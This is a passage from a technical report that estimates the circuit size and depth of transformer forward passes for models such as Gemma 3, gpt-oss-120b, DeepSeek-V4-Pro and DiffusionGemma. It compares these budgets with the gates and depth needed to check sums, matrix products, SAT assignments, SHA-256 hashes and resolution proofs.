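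The main weakness is that sixteen-bit numbers may have too little range for a model trained in BF16, especially if the circuit postpones normalisation and has to handle the raw vectors. Normalising first would raise the depth to about 35,000. Wider numbers would add many gates but few levels.

Another option is to keep numbers in floating point between sums, but add the products within each sum as the very wide integers described earlier, rounding once at the end. Merrill and Sabharwal define addition this way in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A sum then takes roughly 150 levels, including shifting each product into place and converting the result back, and the model again takes about 35,000. However, the wide additions would take several times as many gates as the low estimate.

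None of these circuits reproduces the rounding of the original hardware, so they meet only Sheffield and colleagues' looser standard. A bit-exact copy of a model that rounds after every addition would need a depth closer to 130,000, or more if the hardware adds some terms one after another instead of in a tree.

### Threshold gates

A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, so a sum doesn't need a tree of pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit can simulate a transformer with L layers at depth

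3 + (9 + 2s) × L

where s is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds up as many floating-point numbers as there are tokens. Computing the embedding takes three levels. Each layer then has three lookup tables of three levels each and two sums over the context. Since s is the same for any number of tokens, the depth stays constant however long the context is.

With 26 layers, the formula gives 237 + 52s, but this isn't a usable depth for Gemma because the proof only requires s to be constant and doesn't give its value. The lookup tables are a bigger problem because each has a gate for every possible input, and the proof applies them to the complete vector at a token position. The proof keeps the tables to a polynomial size by assuming that the number of bits in this vector is proportional to the logarithm of the context length. In Gemma, the vector has 18,432 bits, so a table would need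 2¹⁸⁴³² gates, a number with over 5,500 digits and far above Sheffield and colleagues' cap of 10²⁶.

The theorem describes behavior as input length grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that it doesn't rule out transformers solving hard problems on short inputs, and they leave converting an actual transformer into a circuit to later work. Calculating that circuit's depth in threshold gates would require a separate circuit for each sum and product, as in the Boolean estimate above.

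### Context length and experts

Context length barely affects depth. Increasing the context from 1,000 to 32,768 tokens raises the hand-calculated depth of Gemma 3 1B from 4,450 to 4,490, while the low estimate of its gate count rises about 40-fold. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that, for a dense transformer with a width of 4,000, the depth at a billion tokens is less than twice the depth at one token.

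The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is less clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their tool on a plain one with 11 billion active parameters and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that using experts probably reduces depth.

But the two models differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which alone would reduce the depth from 11,268 to about 6,600, nearly two-thirds of the way to 4,096. The rest of the reduction comes from shallower layers, which have 146 levels each instead of 235. The experts may not be the reason for that either, because the mixture-of-experts model is also narrower and the tool ran it with only 512 tokens. If it also lacks Gemma's extra normalisations, that would remove another 50 levels per layer by the hand calculation, and more by the tool's. Experts may still reduce depth indirectly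 by letting developers add parameters without adding layers.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) used the same tool on Gemma 4 and got the opposite result. The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model has a depth of 21,235, and the 31-billion-parameter dense model has a depth of 13,750. The paper explains that the software sorts tokens by expert to save time, and the tool counts the sort even though the function doesn't require it. The two depths are therefore not comparable.

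Whether our circuits need a sort depends on how they get the experts' weights. A circuit that runs every expert needs no sort, and its router adds almost no depth because it can run in parallel with the experts. A circuit that fetches only the chosen weights for each token has to wait for the router, which in gpt-oss-120b adds around 350 Boolean levels to each layer, mostly for picking the best four of 128 experts. The long-context design, in which tokens share their fetches, does need a sort. A standard sorting network for 400,000 pairs has 190 stages, and sorting the pairs and returning the results to their places takes about 1,700 levels per layer. This design uses fewer gates but would roughly triple the depth.

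### Small loops inside a layer

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because it runs 20 rounds of normalisation on the matrix that mixes its four copies of each vector. These rounds need hardly any gates, but Sheffield and colleagues count 100 levels for each set of 20. Each of the 61 layers has two sets, so the rounds account for 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 levels.

Each set works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high depth a flaw in their measure, since such a small computation can't contain much reasoning. They would accept leaving it out.

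They also report that removing the loops shortens the longest path by only 25%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the loops as the dominant part. The likely explanation is that the loops run alongside attention and the feed-forward blocks, so removing them leaves another path that is nearly as long. If the loops' 12,200 levels were instead added to the depth of everything else, they would make up a quarter of the total. The total would then be 48,800 levels, but they also state that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

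That other path would have roughly 9,000 to 13,000 levels, about twice the 5,400 from the formula for a standard transformer. The indexer may account for much of the difference. In each of 30 layers, it has to find the best 1,024 of up to 250,000 entries, and sorting 250,000 entries takes 171 stages. Sheffield and colleagues don't give a breakdown, so this explanation is a guess.

Kimi-K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, is deeper for a different reason. It uses a mechanism that carries a matrix from token to token and updates it at each one. For a million tokens, that would take a million updates, one after another. But each update multiplies the matrix by a second matrix and adds a third, so two consecutive updates can be combined into one of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, as a tree-shaped adder merges blocks of columns.

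Each merge is a matrix multiplication, which takes about eight levels for 128-by-128 matrices. A million tokens need 20 rounds of merging, or about 160 levels per layer, compared with 21 for an ordinary sum over the values. Sheffield and colleagues call this increase in depth moderate. If the updates can't be merged, as in older recurrent networks, the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

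### Running the same layers again

A looped model runs its layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies its depth and gate count by the number of runs. It isn't always deeper than its alternatives, though. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a 12-layer model whose layers can each run up to three times, and compares it with a 36-layer model that does the same amount of computation. The two should have similar depths, but the looped model scored 6.4% higher on mathematics benchmarks.

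DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, goes through its layers up to 48 times. It starts from a block of random tokens and improves the entire block in each step. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that contains more information than the token does. Engels and colleagues give two depths for it:

- 23,571 if people can read what passes between the steps, since only the longest stretch between readable points then counts
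- 608,016 if they can't, since all 48 steps then form a single path

These figures imply that each step adds 12,435 levels and that another 11,136 occur only once, presumably to read the prompt. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the second depth is 160,000 to 210,000 in practice.

To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues reduced each one to its eight most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on their benchmarks, so it apparently doesn't depend on hidden information in the vectors. The retained tokens were often guesses at the final text, although many were hard to interpret.

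Whether people can read a model's intermediate steps matters for human oversight, but it doesn't affect what the model can compute. If DiffusionGemma checks a timetable, its verdict can depend on all the steps, so the depth of the check should be compared with the total depth of those steps. The same applies to a model that writes out its reasoning, whether or not anyone can read it.

### Larger and closed models

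Depth grows slowly with model size. Sheffield and colleagues found that, among open models, depth is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

For a closed frontier model, we have to guess the dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that such models probably have around 100 layers. With a width of 16,384 and a context of a million tokens, the formula gives 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300 levels of 32-bit gates. Scaling up Gemma 3 1B's depth by parameter count to the power of 0.26 gives 6,500 to 12,000 levels for the earlier range of 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters.

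| Model, at maximum context | 32-bit gates | Boolean gates, carry-save | Boolean gates, rounding after every addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,954 | 20,000 | 130,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,700 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12,200 to 17,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
| Closed frontier model | 9,000 | 90,000 | 600,000 |

The 32-bit figure for gpt-oss-120b comes from the general formula and assumes that the circuit runs every expert, while the model's Boolean figures assume that the circuit fetches the chosen experts separately for each token. The Boolean figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are rough and mainly cover the normalisation loops. The Boolean figures for the closed model assume the same number of Boolean levels per 32-bit gate as in Gemma.

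OpenAI's only public statement about the depth of its models followed reports about GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running layers repeatedly. In response, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted by Sheffield and colleagues.

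This gives a ratio but no depth, because OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4. It also doesn't specify what counts as one step in the graph. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the 17,000 levels they give as the limit for open models.

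## How large a circuit the checking tasks need

Checking an exam timetable mostly involves looking up the slots of two exams that share a student and comparing them. Many other checks break down into a few operations like these, and we can calculate the size and depth of a circuit for each operation from the length of its input. The counts below use two-input gates, as did the counts for the model. They assume that every part of the input has a fixed position, whereas a language model receives tokens and must first find where each number or name begins.

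### Strings and sums

To compare two strings of n bits, a circuit tests each pair of corresponding bits with one gate and combines the n results with n − 1 AND gates. This takes 2n − 1 gates and has depth 1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉. Comparing two texts of 1,000 characters each, at 8 bits per character, takes 15,999 gates and has depth 14.

Unusually, we know that no smaller circuit exists. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) proves in passing that a circuit whose output depends on N inputs has at least N − 1 two-input gates, because each gate merges at most two wires into one. The comparison depends on 2n bits, so it needs at least 2n − 1 gates. Its depth is also the minimum, because 13 levels could take in only 8,192 of the 16,000 bits.

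One way to check a sum a + b = c is to do the addition and compare the result with c. An n-bit ripple adder takes 5n − 3 gates, and comparing n + 1 digits takes 2n + 1, for a total of 7n − 2. A checker can instead work out the incoming carries for all columns in parallel, because each one follows from the column's two digits and the claimed sum digit. For example, if the digits are 1 and 0 and the claimed sum digit is 0, the incoming carry must be 1. The checker then calculates each column's outgoing carry and tests whether it matches the next column's incoming carry. This also takes 7n − 2 gates, but the depth is only 4 + ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉. For 64-bit numbers that is 446 gates and 11 levels, compared with 126 levels for the ripple adder's carries alone.

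### Products

Long multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes 6n² − 8n gates, and comparing the 2n digits of the result with the claimed product takes 4n − 1 more. For 2,048-bit numbers, the size of the secret primes in some encryption keys, the total is 25 million gates. Carry-save addition reduces the 2,048 rows of the multiplication to two numbers in 18 stages. The column-by-column test then checks whether those two numbers add up to the claimed product, for a total depth of about 72.

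Karatsuba's method, published in 1962, needs fewer gates for long numbers. It splits each factor into a high half and a low half. Multiplying the halves directly takes four products, but the two mixed ones matter only as a sum, and

a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ = (a₁ + a₀)(b₁ + b₀) − a₁b₁ − a₀b₀

so three products are enough. Repeating the split makes the gate count grow as n^1.585 instead of n². Below about 32 bits, the extra additions take more gates than the method saves. For 2,048-bit factors, it needs about 7 million gates and a few hundred levels, if all the adders are shallow. The best known method, by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, takes on the order of n log n steps, but its overheads are far too large for numbers of this length.

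### Looking up variables in a formula

Suppose the task is to check whether a true/false assignment to 2,000 variables satisfies a formula with 10,000 clauses. Each clause is three literals joined by OR, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The assignment satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal.

If the formula is constant, wires run straight from each variable to the clauses that contain it. Each clause takes two gates, which also handle any negations, and joining m clauses takes another m − 1 gates. For m = 10,000, the circuit has 3m − 1 = 29,999 gates and 16 levels.

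If the formula is part of the input, the circuit can't be wired in advance to the variable each literal refers to, so every lookup has to be able to reach all 2,000 variables. In Yianni and Allahyar's encoding, a literal consists of the variable's number in binary and one bit for the sign. With 2,000 variables, that makes 12 bits per literal, or 360,000 bits for the formula's 30,000 literals. We can arrange the variables in rows of 32, so that the low five bits of the number select one variable in every row and the high six bits select a row. A lookup takes one AND and roughly one OR per variable, which comes to about 4,300 gates with the selection logic. The 30,000 lookups take 1.3 × 10⁸ gates, over 4,000 times as many as the circuit with a constant formula, but the depth only doubles, to 33.

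Sorting can replace the separate lookups. The circuit uses a sorting network to group each variable with the literals that refer to it, passes the variable's value along the sorted list, and runs the network in reverse to return the values to their clauses. In this example, sorting would take about 1.8 × 10⁸ gates, which is more than separate lookups need. For a formula ten times as large, sorting takes fewer gates, about 6 × 10⁹ compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for separate lookups. Sorting also adds over 1,000 levels to the circuit's depth.

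Checking a timetable with 200 exams, 6-bit slots and a list of 5,000 pairs that must not clash takes 60,000 gates if the list is built into the circuit. If the list is in the prompt, each pair needs two lookups among the 200 exams' slots, and the count rises to about 2.5 × 10⁷.

### Matching a pattern

A finite automaton reads a text one character at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. To search for a seven-letter word, it needs eight states, one for each possible number of letters matched so far, from zero to seven. The current state and the character being read determine the next state.

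A circuit can process the text one character at a time. If it uses one wire for each of q states, each step takes q(2q − 1) gates. With eight states, a step takes 120 gates and has depth 4. A text of 10,000 characters therefore takes 1.2 million gates. The total depth is 40,000 because each step needs the previous step's result.

The circuit can instead treat each character as a table that gives the next state for every possible current state. It combines two neighbouring tables into one that describes the effect of both characters. To fill in the entry for state 3, for example, it looks up state 3 in the left table and then looks up the result in the right one. The grouping makes no difference, so the circuit can combine the tables in a tree, as the tree-shaped adder does for an automaton with two states, "carry" and "no carry". After 14 rounds, one table covers the entire text, and its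 entry for the starting state gives the answer.

Each combination takes q²(2q − 1) = 960 gates at depth 4, so the total is 9.6 million gates and a depth of 56. The tree needs eight times as many gates because it follows all eight possible starting states instead of one. In both designs, producing the table for each character adds a couple of hundred gates.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can carry out this tree in a number of layers proportional to log T, where T is the length of the text. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough. For example, a single attention layer can count the ones in a text, and a feed-forward block can then test whether the count is odd. Other automata, such as those whose steps can shuffle five objects into any order, probably need more layers as the text gets longer. A constant-depth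 transformer of reasonable width could handle them only if two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different were the same.

With AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs, a Boolean circuit can also have constant depth, but it needs many more gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) cuts the text into intervals, goes through every combination of states at the boundaries, and tests all the intervals at once. At depth three, this takes around 2⁴⁹⁰ gates for our 10,000 characters, ignoring constant factors in the exponent.

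### Matrix products

A circuit can check that AB = C for three n-by-n matrices by multiplying A by B and comparing the result with C, which takes n³ multiplications. If A and B hold 8-bit integers, each multiplication produces 64 one-bit products. Each of these needs an AND gate and a five-gate full adder, so one multiplication takes 384 gates. For n = 1,000, the circuit has 3.8 × 10¹¹ gates and about 90 levels.

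A test of whether AB = C that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 takes about 3n² multiplications. It chooses a vector r of random numbers, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cr. If C is correct, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. Once the other random numbers are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry can make the row's product with r zero and hide the error. With 20-bit random numbers, the test misses a wrong answer less than once in a million times. It needs about 6 × 10⁹ gates, a sixtieth of the full check. The depth is higher, at about 160 levels, because the multiplication by A can't start until Br has been computed.

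The 20,000 random bits are extra inputs, since neither a Boolean circuit nor a forward pass generates randomness. The vector cannot be fixed in advance, because anyone who knew it could construct a wrong C that passes the check.

### Hashing a block

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that turns a message of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. It processes the message in 512-bit blocks, each of which updates a 256-bit state. The *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits* collection includes a circuit for one block with 22,573 AND gates and 110,644 XOR gates. Two-input gates can absorb the circuit's inverters, so it has 133,217 gates by the convention used here. Checking a claimed fingerprint adds 511 gates.

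Most of these gates do addition. A block takes 64 rounds, with about 600 additions of 32-bit numbers. Removing the collection's extra XOR in each column would save roughly 18,000 gates. The other operations are rotations, which need only wires, and small bitwise functions. One of these functions outputs the majority of three bits. It normally takes five gates, but *SHA256 with Boolean API*, a guide from Zama, which makes software for computing on encrypted data, factors it into four.

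The longest path in the published circuit has 1,607 AND gates, plus XOR gates that add more levels. With carry-save addition and tree-shaped adders, a round takes about 23 levels and a block about 1,500, but the circuit then has around 240,000 gates. A message of 1,000 characters fills 16 blocks. Each block needs the previous block's output, and nobody knows how to start it earlier, so even the shallower design takes 24,000 levels for the whole message.

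### Evaluating a circuit from the prompt

When the prompt describes the computation to run, a universal circuit can carry it out. Such a circuit can imitate any circuit with up to n gates, using extra input bits to set switches that route the wires. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites two designs by Leslie Valiant, with 5n log₂ n and 4.75n log₂ n AND gates. Each AND is part of a switch that also has up to three XORs, so the second design has up to 19n log₂ n gates in total. Imitating the 30,000-gate formula check therefore takes up to about 8.5 million gates.

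A universal circuit's size must be at least on the order of n log n, because its input includes a description of the circuit it imitates, which takes about n log n bits.

Valiant's designs take the switch settings as input. A prompt is more likely to contain a list of gates, with entries such as "gate 17 is the AND of gates 3 and 9". A circuit that works from this list has to look up two earlier values for every gate, which takes roughly 2n² gates. For the formula check, counting its 2,000 inputs in n, that is about 2 × 10⁹ gates.

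Depth is a greater obstacle than size. A gate may depend on the one listed just before it, so in the worst case the lookups happen one after another. At about 20 levels each, 30,000 gates then take about 600,000 levels. If the list sorts the gates into the formula check's 16 layers, about 320 levels are enough. Researchers doubt that a much shallower design exists for the general case. If circuit evaluation always had a polynomial-size circuit with depth close to log n, every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm would have one as well.

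### Replaying a program

A processor reads and writes memory at addresses that depend on the data, so here too the circuit needs gates for every address. A simple 32-bit processor with 65,536 words of memory needs roughly 10,000 gates per step for its arithmetic and registers. Fetching an instruction, reading a word and writing a word together take about seven gates per bit of memory, or 15 million gates per step. Replaying 10,000 steps takes 1.5 × 10¹¹ gates and around a million levels.

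The check is far easier if the input also includes a complete record of the run, with every memory access and the registers after every step. The circuit can then test all the steps at the same time. To check the memory, it sorts the accesses by address and time and confirms that each read returns the value last written there. This takes about 8 × 10⁸ gates and 1,700 levels. *Local reductions* (2013) cites a method that converts T steps of such a machine into a formula whose size is proportional to T log T. However, the record is long, at over 6 million bits for 10,000 steps.

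### Checking a proof

A resolution proof shows that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Each step takes two earlier clauses, one containing a variable x and the other its negation, and joins the rest of both into a new clause. The proof succeeds when it reaches an empty clause.

The proof includes every new clause in full, so a circuit can check all the steps in parallel. Suppose clauses have up to 20 literals of 12 bits each. For each step, the circuit compares up to 40 literals from the two earlier clauses with up to 20 in the new clause to confirm that the remaining literals all appear there. These comparisons take about 20,000 gates per step, or 2 × 10⁸ gates for a 10,000-step proof from 10,000 initial clauses. Fetching the two earlier clauses for every step takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ gates, or about 8 × 10⁹ if the circuit sorts the requests. If it looks up each clause separately, the depth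 is only about 50.

There is no comparable formula for checking proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them, often has to expand definitions and run computations to see whether two expressions are equal, so even a short proof can take a very long time to check. We can only assume a number of processor steps and treat the check as a program to replay. For 100 million steps and as many words of memory, a circuit without a record of the run needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ gates. A record reduces this to about 3 × 10¹³ gates, but the record itself is about 60 billion bits long.

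### Constraints are not gates

Some systems let a person prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. TinyRAM does this for programs, ZKUNSAT for resolution proofs and zkPi for Lean proofs. Researchers in this field usually measure the size of a computation in constraints, and a constraint count can't be used as a gate count.

A typical constraint is an equation between numbers modulo a large prime, often about 254 bits long. One constraint can multiply two such numbers, which would take a Boolean circuit several hundred thousand gates, and additions add almost nothing to the number of constraints. The prover supplies all the intermediate values, and the constraints only test them. To check a division, for instance, the system multiplies the supplied quotient by the divisor and compares the product with the dividend.

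Bitwise operations take comparatively many constraints. An XOR is one Boolean gate, but in these systems it needs a multiplication or a workaround. Barretenberg, a software library for such proofs, stores each bit as a separate digit in a larger base, so that ordinary addition can compute the XOR. In decimal, 1011 + 0110 = 1121, and the odd digits mark the positions where the XOR is 1. Zcash's *16-bit table chip for SHA-256* uses a lookup table instead. One constraint may therefore correspond to a single gate or to hundreds of thousands.

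### The tasks side by side

| Task | Example | Gates, formula | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two strings | 8,000 bits each | 2n − 1 | 15,999 | 14 |
| Check a sum | 64 bits | 7n − 2 | 446 | 11 |
| Check a product, long multiplication | 2,048 bits | 6n² − 4n − 1 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 72 |
| Check a product, Karatsuba | 2,048 bits | order of n^1.585 | 7 × 10⁶ | a few hundred |
| Check an assignment, constant formula | 2,000 variables, 10,000 clauses | 3m − 1 | 29,999 | 16 |
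| Check an assignment, formula as input | the same | about 6mv | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 33 |
| Match a pattern, in order | 8 states, 10,000 characters | Tq(2q − 1) | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 40,000 |
| Match a pattern, tree | the same | (T − 1)q²(2q − 1) | 9.6 × 10⁶ | 56 |
| Check a matrix product in full | 1,000 by 1,000, 8-bit | 384n³ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 90 |
| Check a matrix product, Freivalds | the same | about 5,900n² | 6 × 10⁹ | 160 |
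| Hash a block, published circuit | 512 bits | – | 133,217 | over 1,607 |
| Hash a block, shallow circuit | 512 bits | – | 240,000 | 1,500 |
| Evaluate a circuit from a list | 30,000 gates, any order | about 2n² | 2 × 10⁹ | 600,000 |
| Replay a program | 10,000 steps, 65,536 words | about 224ts | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 million |
| Replay a program with a record | the same | order of t log² t | 8 × 10⁸ | 1,700 |
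| Check a resolution proof | 10,000 steps | about 4kbtN | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 50 |

In the formulas, m is the number of clauses, v the number of variables, q the number of states, T the number of characters, t the number of steps and s the number of words of memory. For the resolution proof, k is the number of literals per clause, b the bits per literal and N the average number of earlier clauses, here 15,000.

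### What "needs" means

Except for the string comparison, these are sizes of known circuits, not proven minimums. Gate elimination, the main method for proving a minimum, fixes one input bit at a time and counts the gates that become unnecessary. If every fixed bit removes at least three gates, a circuit with n input bits must have at least about 3n gates.

Li and Yang used this method in 2022 to prove a lower bound of 3.1n gates, minus a lower-order term, for functions called affine dispersers. This slightly improved on the 3.01n that Kulikov and colleagues cited. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) still described 3.1n as the state of the art in April. In October, Li and Zhong reported a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 3.5n. According to Yianni and Allahyar, a revision of 3 November raises that to 4n, minus a small term.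 Until others have checked the preprint, 3.1n is the safer figure. The method may not go much further, because *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) notes that the arguments behind an earlier record cannot reach even 5n.

These bounds are all tiny. Even a bound of 4n would be only 72,000 gates for a 1,000-token prompt to Gemma 3 1B. A random function of 60 input bits almost certainly needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ gates, nearly 40 times the low estimate for Gemma on that prompt. Every check in the table is in NP, and nobody has proved a similar bound for any task in NP.

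The gap is just as wide for a problem that most researchers consider hard. Yianni and Allahyar study whether a formula has a satisfying assignment when the input contains only the formula. They prove that circuits for this problem need at least about 17/7, or 2.43, gates per input bit as the formulas grow very long. For formulas with 16,383 variables and as many clauses, their exact inequality gives a lower bound of only about 800,000 gates, or 1.09 per bit. With 2,047 variables and as many clauses, it doesn't improve on the elementary bound of N − 1 gates for N input bits, which is 73,691 gates. The best known methods for solving the problem take exponential time in the worst case.

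Lower bounds on depth are equally weak. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives about 2 log₂ n as the best bound for an explicit function, which is 28 levels for the 18,000 bits of a 1,000-token prompt. Li and Zhong note that even for circuits of logarithmic depth, no one has proved a lower bound on size that grows faster than n.

Much stronger bounds exist for constant-depth circuits whose only gates are AND and OR with any number of inputs. Such a circuit needs exponentially many gates to test whether the number of ones in its input is odd, while a circuit of two-input gates can test n bits with n − 1 XORs. In September 2026, OpenAI published a function that is even harder for the AND/OR circuits at depth three. These results have little bearing on a transformer because its sums can count the ones directly.

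We can therefore show that a check fits within a given size and depth by giving a circuit that does it. Showing that it doesn't fit would require a lower bound, and no one has a useful lower bound for any of these tasks for circuits as large as a forward pass. A claim that a check doesn't fit is almost always a conjecture, based on how long people have looked for a better circuit without finding one. Even a proof would show only that any smaller circuit gets some input wrong. Carmosino and colleagues study whether there is an efficient way to find that input.

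## Comparing the gate and depth budgets with the tasks at realistic input lengths

A 1,000-token prompt gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 17,000 input bits. The circuit that processes them has 3.6 × 10¹⁶ gates by the low estimate, or about two trillion per bit. Most checks on an input of that length need far fewer gates. Depth is a tighter limit, because a chain of a few hundred dependent steps can exceed it.

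To compare the budgets with the tasks, we convert tokens to bits. Gemma 3 uses 18 bits per token. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a smaller vocabulary of 128K, which takes about 17 bits per token, so T tokens take up n = 17T bits.

Real prompts hold less of a problem's input than this. A token with three decimal digits distinguishes only 1,000 cases, or about 10 bits, and spaces, brackets and instructions take up tokens too. The comparison below assumes perfect packing, so it overstates the size of the numbers, formulas and proofs that fit. For tasks that work on characters, it instead assumes four characters per token, which is about the average for English and expands to 32 bits.

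### Gates

The next table uses the circuits from the previous section and the largest instance of each task that fits in the prompt. The budgets are the low estimates.

| Task | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate budget of DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | **3.6 × 10¹⁶** | **4.0 × 10¹⁸** | **5.5 × 10¹⁹** |
| Compare two texts | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| Check a sum | 4.0 × 10⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁷ |
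| Match a pattern with 8 states, tree | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁹ |
| Hash the text with SHA-256 | 8.4 × 10⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁹ |
| Check a matrix product in full | 4 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Check an assignment, formula as input | 5 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Evaluate a circuit from a list | 1 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Check a resolution proof | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
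| Check a product, long multiplication | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Four lists, trying every combination | 7 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Replay 100 million program steps | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| No satisfying assignment, trying all | over 10³⁸ | over 10²⁴⁰⁰ | over 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

Every task from comparing texts to long multiplication fits by a wide margin. Long multiplication needs the most gates of these tasks. The gate budget is 500,000 times what it needs at a million tokens, and over 300 million times what it needs at 1,000 tokens.

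Two tasks come close to the budget. One is replaying 100 million steps with 100 million words of memory, the earlier guess for a hard Lean proof. The circuit for this task stays the same size as the prompt gets longer, but the budget grows. The circuit is more than 50 times the budget at 1,000 tokens, takes half of it at 100,000, and fits comfortably at a million.

In the other task, the prompt contains four lists of 100-bit numbers, and someone claims that no choice of one number from each list adds up to a given total. Trying every combination uses a sixtieth of the budget at 100,000 tokens, exceeds the budget from about 400,000 tokens, and uses 12 times the budget at a million.

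A better circuit avoids this problem. It computes the sum of every pair from the first two lists, and subtracts the sum of every pair from the other two lists from the target total. It then sorts all the results together and checks whether any neighbouring values are equal. For a million tokens, this takes about 10¹⁵ gates, a tiny fraction of the gate budget.

The last row, checking an unproved claim that *no* timetable satisfies the rules, is far beyond any budget. In the formula version, a 1,000-token prompt can describe about 130 true/false variables, which have over 10³⁸ possible assignments. The best method with a proven worst-case limit takes about 1.31^v steps for v variables and clauses of three literals. For 130 variables that is around 10¹⁵ steps, each needing many gates. At 100,000 tokens, with 8,000 variables, this method is also hopeless in the worst case, although many formulas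 of that size are easy in practice.

### The crossover exponent

We can summarise the gate budget with a single number, the exponent k at which nᵏ equals the budget:

k = log(gate budget) / log(n)

A task whose circuit has n² gates fits if k is above 2, and one with n³ gates fits if k is above 3.

| Prompt | Input bits | k | Change in k if the budget is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
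| 1,000 tokens | 17,000 | 3.91 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.7 million | 2.99 | 0.16 |
| 1 million tokens | 17 million | 2.73 | 0.14 |

The exponent falls as the prompt grows, even though the budget rises. Most of the budget comes from the weight products, which take the same number of gates for every token. The budget is therefore roughly 2 × 10¹² × n, which gives

k ≈ 1 + 12.3 / log₁₀ n

The factor of two trillion equals nearly three powers of n when n is 17,000, but less than two when n is 17 million. Making the input 100 times longer gives the model about 110 times as many gates, while an n³ circuit needs a million times as many. An n⁴ circuit fits within the gate budget up to about 750 tokens, an n³ circuit up to about 90,000, and an n² circuit at every length the model accepts.

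Errors in the gate count have little effect on k. Multiplying the budget by ten adds 1 / log₁₀ n to k, which is 1 / 6.23 = 0.16 at 100,000 tokens. The low and high estimates at that length differ by a factor of seven and give k values of 2.99 and 3.12. Using 18 bits per token instead of 17 would change k by 0.01.

For the same reason, k barely distinguishes between models. At 1,000 tokens, Gemma 3 1B has about 1/70 as many gates as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its k is 3.46. The range for a closed frontier model, 7 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁸ gates, corresponds to k values from 4.0 to 4.4.

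The exponent applies to n, the number of input bits, while textbook running times often use a different quantity. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes N³ multiplications, but the matrices have N² entries, so the circuit grows only as n^1.5. Similarly, the work of checking every triple of exams is cubic in the number of exams, not in the number of tokens. If each exam takes 100 bits to describe, a million tokens hold 170,000 exams, which form about 8 × 10¹⁴ triples. Even at 300 gates per triple, the check takes less than 1% of the gate budget.

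### Depth

This comparison uses two-input Boolean gates for both the model and the tasks. With carry-save addition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's circuit is about 300,000 levels deep at the maximum context and only slightly shallower for shorter prompts. The tasks are the same size as before.

| Task | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two texts | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Check a sum | 17 | 24 | 27 |
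| Match a pattern with 8 states, tree | 48 | 76 | 88 |
| Check a product, long multiplication | 80 | 120 | 140 |
| Evaluate a circuit from a list, any order | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
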